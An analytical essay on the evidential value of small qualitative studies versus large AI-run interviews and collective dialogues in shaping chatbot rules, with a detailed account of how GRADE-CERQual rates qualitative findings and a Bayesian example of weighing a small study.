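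Averages can hide a minority's objection. Suppose a community makes up 2% of a chatbot's users and all its members find a certain phrase degrading, while nobody else minds. A perfect survey would show that 2% of users object, and a company that followed the majority would keep the phrase. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain only about 20 members of the community, so talking to 12 of them for two hours would reach only slightly fewer members, in much more depth. But survey researchers could also recruit extra members of the community and report their answers separately. That would solve the problem of averaging, so the example is a stronger reason to study minorities separately than to use small samples.

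The better argument for small groups is that they produce reasons. Unlike a vote, a good reason doesn't count for more when more people give it. The participant who mentioned services to black schools had noticed something missing from the chatbot's explanation, and a developer can check whether that is true without asking how many people agree. Reasons also help with cases the group never discussed. A developer who knows only that participants disliked the scholarship answer might fix just that answer, but knowing that it could discourage someone on thin evidence would also help with questions about visas or mortgages.

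Defenders of community research often treat experience as a form of knowledge. They make what philosophers call a standpoint argument, that people who are treated unequally can notice things that those in charge miss. This is plausible as a claim about evidence, since someone whom strangers regularly assume to be in the country illegally will recognise a veiled version of the insult sooner than most engineers. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) argues that evaluations without deep engagement from marginalised communities can underestimate harm.

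The idea that experience gives people the final word on what an AI should do is much harder to defend, because two people with the same experience may draw opposite conclusions from it. One woman who has faced harassment may want a chatbot to refuse all sexual insults, while another may want help understanding the messages she receives. Both know things the developer doesn't, but the developer still has to choose between what they want.

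### Who speaks, and whether anyone has to listen

Organisers have a lot of control over a small study. Google DeepMind chose the four communities partly because it could recruit them, required fluent English, selected the conversations and wrote the rules. Companies that consult experts have similar control. *Scientific American* reported that around 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic in late March 2026 to discuss how to teach a chatbot to be good, and that one of them was invited through a friend of a friend. Anthropic says it wants to learn how good character forms and isn't trying to align its models with any one tradition. An informal guest list is acceptable for that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the world's religions had approved Claude's values. Readers should also know how the company drew up the list.

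Another danger is that one or two people come to stand for a whole community. Southeast Asia has 11 countries, and STELA had 12 Southeast Asian participants. The researchers acknowledge that the communities they studied are large and varied. But they didn't ask participants to reach agreement, and a single comment could be enough to create a rule, so "the community wants this" may mean that one person said it and the others didn't object. They answer that later studies can confirm or complicate the themes, and that themes shared by several communities are the most likely to hold up. That is reasonable for the rule on citations, which came up in all four communities. For a rule that came from only one, they could have sent the wording to 50 more members of that community and asked what was wrong with it.

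The last worry is that a company may consult people for show. Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can be extractive, with communities giving their time mainly to improve a developer's product. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends paying participants, as STELA did. Payment makes the exchange fairer but gives participants no influence over the result. Abiri complains that Anthropic helped show that the public could write principles for an AI, then published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026 that doesn't mention the exercise. He argues that publishing the document reveals the company's reasoning but doesn't make the company answerable to the people Claude affects. His charge that Anthropic ignored the evidence is a little too strong, since Ovadya and colleagues report that it used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

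Defenders of consultation can reply that input with no formal power sometimes changes minds inside a company, and that demanding a binding vote every time would mean fewer people are consulted. Both points are fair, as long as the company doesn't describe advice as consent. A scale from Ovadya and colleagues helps show the difference. At the lowest level, the company decides alone. At the next, the public's answers inform the decision, but the company still decides as it likes. At the third, the company adopts the public's decision by default unless it uses a veto process that it set out beforehand. Above that, the public's decision is binding.

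They cite STELA as an early experiment but don't place it on this scale. Since the paper mentions no commitment by Google DeepMind to adopt any of the rules, STELA could at most have informed the company's decisions, even if it had recruited 44,000 people instead of 44.

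## Do interviews run by AI with thousands of people solve the problem?

A language model can interview 44,000 people in a week because it can talk to all of them at once, whereas Google DeepMind could hardly have held STELA's focus groups with that many. With so many people, chance hardly affects the results. But a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers, and it creates a new problem because nobody can read all the answers.

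### How a language model conducts an interview

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system. The researchers write the main questions. During a text chat, a language model checks whether the participant has already answered the next question, rewords that question to fit the conversation, and writes follow-ups. If a student mentions getting help from a friend, for example, the model might ask why she chose that friend. Some other systems give the model only broad themes and let it write every question.

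Afterwards, a model codes the transcripts, using either categories the researchers have defined or categories it generates. The researchers can then count how many people raised each concern.

Small samples often miss rare experiences and give imprecise estimates. Interviewing thousands of people largely removes both limits. If a chatbot harms one user in 1,000, the chance of interviewing at least one harmed user rises from about 3% with 30 people to 71% with 1,250, and with 80,000 the researchers should expect about 80 such users. The margin of error around a figure of 50% falls from 18 percentage points with 30 people to about a third of a point with 80,000. Researchers can also compare teachers with lawyers, or Kenya with Korea, and have plenty of people in each group. The figures above assume that the researchers choose participants at random.

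### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic (2025) tested its new tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. It recruited them through websites where people do small paid tasks. Claude drafted the questions, staff edited them, and Claude interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. In the general group, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. Like the student who pretended to have written everything alone, one fact-checker kept quiet about it, saying "I don't tell anyone my process".

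The second study was far larger. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages. The most common worry, raised by 27%, was that AI is unreliable. About 3%, or some 2,400 people, were concerned about harm to children and other vulnerable groups. At that rate, a sample of 30 would include about one such person on average.

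It is harder to find anything that Anthropic changed because of these interviews. After the first study, it said it was sharing the findings with two advisory boards. After the second, it said that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and reinforced work already under way, and that its next study would look at users' wellbeing. It names no rule or product feature that it altered. Anthropic more clearly connects its study of requests for personal guidance in about 639,000 conversations to the training data for newer models, one of which flattered users half as often as its predecessor when they asked about relationships. This may be partly because engineers can train a model to avoid a bad reply they have found in a log, while people interviewed about their hopes for AI seldom point to a particular reply.

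### Who volunteers, and what the interviewer asks

Anthropic acknowledges that it interviewed users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. It also filtered out nearly three in ten of its initial 112,846 responses, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*.

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), a survey from the same company, gives an idea of how much self-selection matters. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, in November and December 2025 and weighted the sample to match the census.

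| Who answered | How they answered | Share worried about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| North American Claude users | In their own words, to an AI interviewer | 25% (jobs and the economy) |
| Americans who use AI at work every day | From a list of 20 possible harms | 54% |
| All Americans in the survey | From the same list | 64% |
| Americans who don't use AI | From the same list | 70% |

Self-selection probably explains only part of the gap. People who use AI at work every day worry less than people who don't use it, so interviews with keen users will understate the public's concern. But even daily users were more than twice as likely to report this worry as the people Claude interviewed. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the question format, since people tick more worries on a list than they bring up unprompted.

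Interviewing more people doesn't make their accounts of their own behaviour more accurate either. In the study of professionals, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work and 35% said it mainly did the tasks for them. In Anthropic's usage data, the split was almost even, at 47% to 49%. The two studies covered different people, and one counted participants while the other counted tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misremembered. Anthropic's privacy terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their usage, which would be a better test of whether their accounts are accurate.

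### Are the follow-up questions any good?

Guven and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of data quality between AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned university students to an AI or human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with their studies. All the interviews used the same text chat, so the main difference was the interviewer.

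In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. The human interviewers got longer answers to each question, though this difference may have been due to chance. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents the software and reports the same experiment, gives average ratings of 3.8 for the humans and 3.5 for the AI. Guven and colleagues found no reliable difference, but with so few students they couldn't rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point.

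The comparison was partly unfair to the human interviewers, who were trained but not expert and had to type their questions. Most interviewers talk, which leaves much less time between questions. On the other hand, the AI was a very small model that could run on the researchers' own server, and a leading model from 2026 would probably ask better questions.

The researchers also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, because the software kept repeating questions and in one case produced long, irrelevant passages. They were right to fix it before continuing, but those four were roughly one in six of the interviews the AI conducted, and a team running thousands at once might not notice such a fault until the end. A bad instruction to an AI interviewer can affect every interview in the study, not just the share that one human interviewer with a bad habit would spoil. For the study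 of professionals, Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into the AI's instructions, which could have nudged all 1,250 conversations towards what it expected to hear.

Participants disagree about how deep these interviews go. Nearly 98% of the professionals in Anthropic's study rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 29% of 66 participants found the questions too generic, and only 20% said the follow-ups had helped them give more detail. Both can be true because a short, polite chat can be pleasant without going deep. The software engineering researchers advise against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics or studies that need deep emotional engagement. Their advice would apply to much of the research on AI companions.

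Follow-up questions can also shape the findings they seem to uncover. Anthropic reports that many users began by talking about productivity but brought up other priorities when the AI asked what they hoped productivity would make possible. Someone who wanted help with emails turned out to want more time with family. That may well be true, but most people would give that sort of answer if asked why they want to save time, so it's weak evidence that they had family in mind when they started using the software.

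### Asking the public to write the rules

A company that relies on interviews about people's hopes and fears still has to work out the rules itself. *Collective dialogues* produce results that are closer to rules. In these online sessions, hundreds of people answer questions in their own words and react to one another's answers, and the organizers use software to look for statements that very different groups support.

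The researchers behind *Chain of Alignment* used this method to set goals for how a chatbot should handle three kinds of mental health conversation:

1. About 300 Americans took part in a collective dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted goals from the statements with the broadest support.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the goals in a two-hour workshop.
3. Another 300 or so Americans voted. A goal survived if more than 75% of them supported it, including more than 66% of the demographic group that liked it least.
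4. The experts helped to turn the goals into between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation.

Support for the final sets of goals ranged from 96% to 98%, and it was at least 92% in every group. An earlier project that asked the public about a policy instead of goals reached 76%. The researchers suggest that people agree more easily on what they want than on how to get it, which seems right. Support for the goals therefore doesn't show support for the rules, because the public never voted on them.

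The evidence that the rules would serve the goals comes from the seven experts, who judged whether each rule would help or hurt each goal. On average, the share who expected a rule to help was 35 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to hurt, which is far from unanimous. Recruiting 6,000 members of the public instead of 600 would not have made this forecast more reliable, because it would still have come from a very small panel of experts.

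Discussion plays a larger part in Meta's Community Forums. The first had 1,545 participants in four countries and the second about 900 in five. Participants talk in small groups, put questions to experts, and fill in the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers can see how opinions shift. As in any focus group, discussion makes the answers within a group more alike, but this matters less in a study of this size. With groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the 1,545 people would provide as much information as about 813 independent ones. But the percentages come from a questionnaire the organisers wrote, so an objection they hadn't thought of can come up in discussion without appearing in the results.

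OpenAI has tied public input more directly to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the rules. This makes the result weaker support for the Model Spec.

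OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people and postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, although participants supported both. Its argument on political content is a good one. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and nobody can see the effect of sending millions of tailored messages by looking at just one.

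OpenAI's exercise with about 1,000 people led to changes in its rules, while Anthropic doesn't name any changes that came from its 80,508 interviews. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI asked about cases its rules already covered, so for each disagreement there was a sentence it could rewrite. But OpenAI was free to ignore the answers, and it didn't ask participants whether the new wording matched what they meant.

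### What gets lost when a machine reads the answers

Models are good at sorting short answers. Pew Research Center compared a model's coding of open-ended survey answers with human coding and reached 89% agreement. Pew repeatedly adjusted the instructions after looking at the disagreements, so agreement on new answers might be a little lower.

Even a small error rate can ruin the estimate for a rare theme, just as a few bogus respondents can in a survey. Suppose 1% of 80,508 people describe a certain harm. If the model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, the researchers will report

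0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

which is nearly three times the true figure. About 2,300 transcripts would carry the label, and in roughly 1,600 of them it would be wrong. The usual margin of error would be only about a tenth of a point, so the result would look extremely precise. Luckily this is easy to check. If people read 200 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, they will soon see that most don't belong there. They should read some of the unflagged ones as well, to find out what the model missed.

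The results also depend on how a category is defined. Anthropic reports that 27% of its interviewees were concerned about unreliability, based on how its software classified their answers to the question about concerns. The figure was 37% when the software looked for substantive discussion of the same problem anywhere in the interview. Neither figure is wrong, but someone writing a guideline could cite whichever suited their argument.

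Many qualitative researchers have a deeper objection. Braun and Clarke hold that a theme is an interpretation that a particular person builds by engaging with the data. If so, when a model labels 80,000 transcripts, neither the model nor anyone else has done the analysis. Even at ten minutes each, Anthropic's interviews add up to more than 13,000 hours of conversation, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one interviewer. Guven and colleagues quote a standard for good qualitative work called cognitive empathy, which is how well the researcher understands the way participants see the world and themselves. It's hard to see how a researcher could understand participants that well when nobody has read their interviews.

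Defenders of machine coding can reply that counting how many people mention job loss is a simpler task, and that human coders get tired and inconsistent over thousands of answers. Machines can also free researchers to read a few hundred transcripts properly. That reply is convincing for counts but much less so for understanding what people meant, where OpenAI's experience supports the critics. OpenAI tried both an automated method and a researcher reading by hand to turn people's answers into proposed rules. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed it.

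Summaries can also remove disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria for a good reply that the same OpenAI participants wrote and rated for each request. After software discarded the unusable ones, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests. The researchers also used software and human review to make a short version, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. In the full list, one criterion was to state a clear moral objection and another was to stay neutral and not scold. Neither is in the short version, where the four criteria are to warn about the law, challenge stereotypes, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage job adverts aimed at men. A company that read only those four would not learn that people had disagreed about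 whether a chatbot should pass moral judgement on its user.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they published the full list too. They also tested how well the criteria predict which reply people prefer. Both versions were right in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%, and in about three-quarters of comparisons when predicting the group's overall ranking. The criteria are therefore more useful for describing a group's preferences than for predicting what any one user wants.

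### When the company is the interviewer

In a small academic study, the interviewer usually has no stake in whether people like the product. Anthropic's interviewees talked about AI with a version of Claude, which introduces itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic at the start of *Anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant's published transcript. People can still criticise Claude directly. One South Korean user said they had talked to "you" instead of a friend when that friendship became strained, and had lost the friend as a result. But it is unknown whether people criticise Claude as freely in these interviews as they would when talking to a stranger, and Anthropic lists this kind of effect among the limitations of its first study.

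The company also chose the questions, supplied the model that coded the answers, and selected the quotations. It has reason to be careful, since only 15% of Americans in its own survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A university could help by interviewing a random half of the volunteers with another company's model and comparing how many complaints each half made.

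Letting outsiders see the data is a partial remedy. Anthropic published the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews, so anyone who distrusts its coding can redo it. For Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Claude usage data to study their own questions. But outsiders can only reanalyse the answers to questions the company chose to ask. They also depend on the company to recruit people, and recruitment is probably the source of most of the bias.

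### Simulated participants

Some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models that simulate them. Simulated answers, however realistic, are a different kind of evidence from the answers people give to an AI interviewer.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants only to test AI interviewers. Each simulated participant has a short biography, traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose, and 200 invented memories, six of which are based on findings from a published interview study. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some errors to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the answer. A good interviewer should be able to draw out the published study's findings.

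To check the simulation, the researchers had five AI interviewers talk to 450 real people about three topics. The interviewers' scores with simulated participants correlated strongly with their scores with real ones, averaging 0.86 across 12 measures, such as the number of leading questions. Experts found excerpts from the simulated interviews about as realistic as those from the real ones.

This is good evidence that simulations can help a company find a clumsy interviewer before it wastes thousands of people's time. The simulated participants can't reveal a new harm, because the relevant findings built into them are ones researchers had already got from real people. Ivey and colleagues also left out hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments, partly because the stakes of simulating them were high. The simulation will therefore tell a company little about how its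 interviewer treats someone in a crisis.

Using simulated participants to decide how a chatbot should behave would be a much bigger mistake. A language model can produce a plausible complaint about a safety response, but it has never confided in a chatbot and received such a response. Even if its answers matched the public's perfectly, the people subject to the resulting rules would have had no say in them.

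## How do health guideline bodies grade qualitative evidence?

Guideline writers have to decide how far to trust interview findings, whether a researcher or a language model conducted the interviews. Health is a useful comparison for AI because its guideline bodies have written rules for this and face similar questions, such as whether people will accept a new practice and whether overworked staff can carry it out.

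The World Health Organization (WHO) first formally used a qualitative evidence synthesis, a systematic review of qualitative studies, in its 2012 OptimizeMNH guidelines on health workers' roles in maternal and newborn care. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* (Wainwright, Zahroh and colleagues, 2023) describes how that project led to GRADE-CERQual, a method of rating confidence in the findings of such reviews. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, now recommends the method for all its qualitative syntheses, and WHO and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also use it.

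Qualitative research has been less accepted in medicine as a whole. In 2016, 76 academics from 11 countries published an open letter asking The BMJ to reconsider its policy of rejecting qualitative papers as a low priority, and the editors defended their priorities. But that dispute was about what a general medical journal should print, and a guideline panel may badly need a finding that few of the journal's readers would care about.

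### How GRADE-CERQual works

Reviewers who use GRADE-CERQual rate each finding separately, and a finding usually draws on several studies. They first write it as a short, explicit statement, since a label such as "workload" is too vague to rate. Then they look for problems under four headings:

- Methodological limitations: did the researchers design and carry out the underlying studies well?
- Coherence: does the finding fit the data in those studies, including data that point the other way?
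- Adequacy of data: are the data rich and plentiful enough to support the finding?
- Relevance: do the studies cover the people, places and subject that the review is about?

Adequacy resembles information power, since a few detailed studies can count for more than many thin ones. Relevance is close to transferability.

Under each heading, the reviewers rate their concerns as none or very minor, minor, moderate or serious. Every finding starts at high confidence, and the reviewers lower it to moderate, low or very low if the concerns justify it. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018) defines confidence as the extent to which a finding is a reasonable representation of the thing it describes. High confidence means that this is highly likely, moderate that it is likely, low that it is possible, and very low that it is unclear.

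In a companion paper, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to combine the four judgements. A serious concern under one heading typically lowers the rating by at least one level, and several smaller concerns together may do the same. Lewin and colleagues advise reviewers not to add up points, because a score would suggest more precision than their judgements have, and not to penalise a finding twice for the same weakness.

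Some researchers have adapted the method to single studies. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, a study of a teaching programme in Rwanda, rated its own main findings this way. This could be useful for AI, where rule-writers may have only one study of a new product. The four questions still make sense, but high confidence is harder to justify when one team's mistakes could affect all the evidence.

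### Rating a finding about lay health workers

One of the reviews behind OptimizeMNH covered programmes that use lay health workers, such as village health workers and birth attendants, to improve the health of mothers and children. Lewin, Bohren and colleagues demonstrate the method with slightly adapted findings from this review. One of these findings is that lay health workers greatly appreciated incentives other than a regular salary, such as bicycles, uniforms, identity badges and payment of their expenses.

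Six studies supported this finding. Five had minor methodological limitations and one had moderate ones, including unclear recruitment and researchers who did not reflect on their own influence. The reviewers had some doubts about how well the finding fitted the data, which they judged moderately rich. The studies came from three continents and covered a fairly wide range of clients and health problems. The reviewers therefore recorded minor concerns under all four headings. No single concern was enough to lower the rating, but together they lowered it one level, to moderate confidence.

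The table compares this finding with two others from the same review and two from a review of how health workers treat women in childbirth.

| Finding | Studies | Methods | Coherence | Adequacy | Relevance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay health workers valued bicycles, badges and similar incentives | 6 | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| Some unsalaried workers strongly wanted regular pay | 2 | Minor | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Low |
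| Workers had difficulty staying safe in dangerous places or at night | 5 | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Moderate |
| Health workers used physical force on women in childbirth | 15 | Moderate | None or very minor | None or very minor | Minor | High |
| Health workers physically restrained women in childbirth | 2 | Moderate | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Very low |

Only two studies, both in Africa, had provided data for the second finding, and the data were thin. Its low rating is therefore not evidence that few lay health workers want a salary. Lewin and colleagues warn that a shortage of data doesn't mean that something is uncommon or unlikely, since researchers may not have studied it much.

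The last finding is an even better reason not to ignore low ratings. Women in Tanzania and Brazil reported bed restraints and mouth gags. Two studies are too few to describe this practice well, but they may be enough to justify an urgent investigation into whether it still happens. A panel that discarded every finding rated below moderate would lose one of the most alarming in the table. An AI regulator with a similar rule could miss a severe harm because only two small studies had reported it.

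### What the findings are used for

A guideline panel has to consider more than whether a treatment works. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to Interpretive Review Findings* (Cooper, Leon and colleagues, 2024) reports that WHO panels have used qualitative syntheses to learn which outcomes matter to people, and to judge their values and preferences, the acceptability and feasibility of an intervention, and its effects on equity. The finding about incentives, for example, could help a panel advise governments on how to run a lay health worker programme, since a ministry should probably budget for bicycles and badges if workers value them.

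A panel needs trials or other studies of effects, not this finding, to show that bicycles keep workers in the job for longer or that the programme saves babies' lives. It rates those studies with a separate GRADE tool. Lewin and colleagues draw the same distinction in an example where high confidence that most users find an intervention very acceptable can support recommending it, but only if its benefits also outweigh its harms.

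### How faithfully reviewers apply it

Wainwright and colleagues searched for reviews that had used the current version of GRADE-CERQual by August 2020 and found 233. In 97 of them, or 42%, the reviewers had seriously misapplied it:

- 43 rated findings that rested on a mixture of qualitative and quantitative data
- 19 used the method to judge the quality of individual studies
- 13 gave a general rating to the findings or the review as a whole
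- 11 used it to appraise the conduct or reporting of the review
- 11 applied it to a quantitative review

The evaluators had concerns about all but 11 of the remaining 136 reviews, although they counted even very minor departures from the guidance. Some reviewers rated short theme labels instead of findings, and others invented scoring systems. Reviews that cited the more detailed 2018 guidance generally did better.

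Six of the reviews without problems were Cochrane reviews, and each had an author or mentor from the team that coordinates GRADE-CERQual. Cochrane also gives reviewers more space to explain their ratings than most journals do, but the pattern suggests the method is hard to learn from written guidance alone. An AI standards body that adopted it would probably need to pay for training.

Most of the evaluators had helped to develop the method, so they may have treated some reasonable adaptations as errors. They tried to limit this by having people outside the coordinating team do part of the assessment. More importantly, they checked whether reviewers followed the instructions, and a review can do that and still reach the wrong conclusion. They also didn't examine how guideline panels used the ratings.

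### Objections to the method

Ratings depend heavily on reviewers' judgement. In the table, the safety finding has more serious concerns than the incentives finding under two headings and the same concerns under the other two, yet both received moderate confidence. The guidance lets reviewers decide how much each concern matters for a particular finding, so another team could easily have rated the safety finding low.

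Some reviewers try to reduce this freedom with fixed rules. *Early warning systems in maternity care*, the plan for a review of maternity staff's views, gives high confidence to any finding with no or minor concerns under all four headings. Under that rule, the finding about incentives would have received high confidence instead of moderate. Wainwright and colleagues count scoring rules as a departure from the guidance. Fixed rules make the last step predictable, but reviewers still have to decide whether each concern is minor or moderate, and much of their disagreement is likely to be about that decision.

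The developers' best defence is that reviewers have to write down their reasons. A reader who disagrees with the safety rating can see that the reviewers called the data "very thin" and argue that this should have counted for more. Lewin and colleagues also expect the method to make ratings more consistent than intuition would, which is plausible, but they have not shown it.

In *Confidence in qualitative synthesised findings*, Tufanaru and Peters see potentially serious flaws in how GRADE-CERQual defines confidence and in how its developers chose and justified the criteria. They make the same criticism of ConQual, a rival method designed for reviews at their own institute, and want both methods revised. They have a point about justification, since GRADE-CERQual's developers give the four headings equal weight only because they have no evidence for any other weighting.

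Grading systems fit interpretive research less well. In their review of parents' views on childhood vaccination, Cooper and colleagues found that long journeys, childcare and the need to earn a living made some poor parents less accepting of vaccination. They had high confidence in this descriptive finding, although it drew on only six studies with fairly thin data. They also reported an explanation based on "neoliberal logic", in which many parents in rich countries see health as a matter of individual choice and responsibility, and some of them resist vaccination campaigns that appeal to authority and the good of the community. This explanation received only moderate confidence, although it drew on 15 studies with rich data.

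The reviewers used a theory of neoliberalism to explain what parents in those studies had said about choice, risk and responsibility, though no parent had talked about neoliberalism. The reviewers worry that interpretations will always be rated lower when findings are checked against the data, because an interpretation is meant to go beyond the data. But for guideline writers, a lower rating seems right, because an explanation with many parts can be wrong in more ways than a description. A health ministry also doesn't need a theory of neoliberalism to open a clinic closer to poor families.

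Some qualitative researchers object to combining studies at all, because each study's findings depend on its setting and on who interpreted them. Lewin and colleagues reply with subtle realism, the view that things exist independently of how we perceive them. Guest and colleagues defend saturation in a similar way. Both arguments are convincing for events, such as a health worker hitting a woman during childbirth, but weaker for themes that depend more on the analyst's interpretation.

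Critics also fear that the technical procedures of evidence-based medicine will weaken research meant to challenge the people in charge. Cooper and colleagues share this fear but think the method can bring such research to decision-makers who would otherwise not see it. They may be right, since a panel with no accepted way to rate qualitative findings can easily excuse leaving them out.

Cooper and colleagues also show how much the wording of a finding can change its rating. Suppose the evidence suggests that a preference for homeopathy is more common among parents in rich countries. Reviewers might have high confidence in a finding that "many parents, particularly in" those countries, have this preference, but they would have to lower the rating to moderate or low if they left out the countries. This sensitivity to wording is a strength of the method, as long as the people who use the finding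 keep the qualification.

### Rating a finding about AI practitioners

AI practitioners often tell interviewers that they have little time or support for work on fairness. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners who work on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, safety and similar goals. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

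The review doesn't include GRADE-CERQual ratings, but it contains enough information for a provisional rating, though Lewin, Bohren and colleagues warn that rating another team's review is difficult and slow. The first step is to leave out the quantitative studies, because mixing quantitative and qualitative data was the most common serious error Wainwright and colleagues found. Surveys featured in 28 of the 161 papers and controlled experiments in two. Even if all 30 were among the papers that mentioned the problem, more than 90 of those papers would remain.

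A first draft of the finding might be that AI practitioners at companies have too little time, staff and support for responsible AI work.

Methodological limitations raise moderate concerns. GRADE-CERQual requires an appraisal of each study's quality, and Deng and colleagues describe none. Recruitment could also have skewed the results. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), one of the earliest studies in the review, interviewed 29 practitioners and recruited through contacts who passed on the invitation. People who care about fairness and feel frustrated may be more likely to accept. It is also more comfortable for practitioners to blame lack of time for neglecting fairness than to admit lack of interest. All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, which gave them useful knowledge but perhaps also an expectation of what they would find.

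The words "too little" raise a coherence problem. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of people who build recommender systems at large technology companies, every participant spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. But most were neutral about having more time for it, and one said, "I understand why this proportionally makes sense." The finding would be better worded as "Many AI practitioners at companies report that responsible AI work gets little time and staff and ranks below product development." Only minor concerns would then remain, mainly because some recent studies describe companies creating dedicated roles.

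Adequacy raises no or very minor concerns, because the claim is simple and rests on more than 90 papers, far more than the lay health worker findings had. The same engineers may appear in more than one study, but only an enormous overlap would make the data inadequate.

Relevance depends on whom the rule is for. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review puts the share with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so its other percentages also need some caution. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) broadens the evidence a little. Its 26 participants included people in Asia and Africa, and fairness often gave way to model performance, deadlines and product features there too. Most of the reviewed studies also concerned older, predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear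 whether the findings apply to companies developing large generative models. The evidence therefore raises moderate concerns about relevance for a standard that covers those companies.

Moderate confidence seems right for a standard that covers the whole industry. High confidence would be defensible for one that covers only established American and European companies that build predictive systems, if someone appraised the individual studies and found no serious faults. After all, the finding about force in childbirth received high confidence despite moderate concerns about methods.

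The rating doesn't make the 120 papers evidence that three-quarters of companies neglect fairness, because a paper could count if it merely mentioned the problem. The finding is most useful for judging whether a requirement is feasible. If a standards body requires detailed fairness testing but not the staff or time to do it, it should expect some companies to treat the tests as paperwork. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage or require dedicated roles and training, and the finding makes that idea worth considering.

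A health panel would try to use trials to find out whether such a requirement would make AI systems fairer, because that is a question about effects. Only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. The review left out studies that tested tools without involving practitioners, so there may be more evidence elsewhere. Still, an AI standards body that used GRADE-CERQual would often have a careful rating of the evidence on practitioners' experiences but very little evidence on what would help.

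Of the 233 reviews that had used the method by 2020, 225 were in health research. NIST's Playbook lists interview studies without rating confidence in their findings, though another AI standards body may have a comparable procedure, as may NIST in unpublished work. NIST could fairly easily add such ratings to the few findings that its suggested actions depend on most, so that organisations using the Playbook could see which suggestions rest on weak evidence.

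## How should a regulator or an AI company weigh a small study?

A health panel can use GRADE-CERQual to rate its confidence in a finding and may still not know whether the finding justifies a rule. A regulator or an AI company has to decide how much a study should change its views, and then how confident it needs to be before it acts.

### How far one study should change a regulator's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours a claim. It is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, a regulator multiplies the odds it gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If the earlier odds were 1 to 4 and the ratio is 8, the odds become 2 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

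Here is an invented example. Researchers interview 24 users of an AI companion app, and six report that the app encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medicine. The regulator wants to know whether this has happened to 20% of users or to 2%. If the researchers picked participants at random and the reports are accurate, there is a 15.5% chance of exactly six reports at the higher rate and a 0.0006% chance at the lower one. The ratio is

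(0.20/0.02)⁶ × (0.80/0.98)¹⁸ ≈ 26,000

so the result favours 20% over 2% by about 26,000 to 1.

Now suppose the researchers recruited until they had six harmed users and 18 unharmed ones, so that they could compare the two groups. Six of the 24 participants would then report the harm whatever its true rate, so the ratio is exactly 1. The sentence "a quarter of participants reported harm" would be true in both papers.

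Most real studies fall somewhere between random selection and a quota, because harmed users are more likely to volunteer.

| How participants came to take part | What six reports in 24 favour | Rate that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20%, by about 26,000 to 1 | 25% |
| Harmed users were three times as likely to volunteer | 20%, by about 21 to 1 | 10% |
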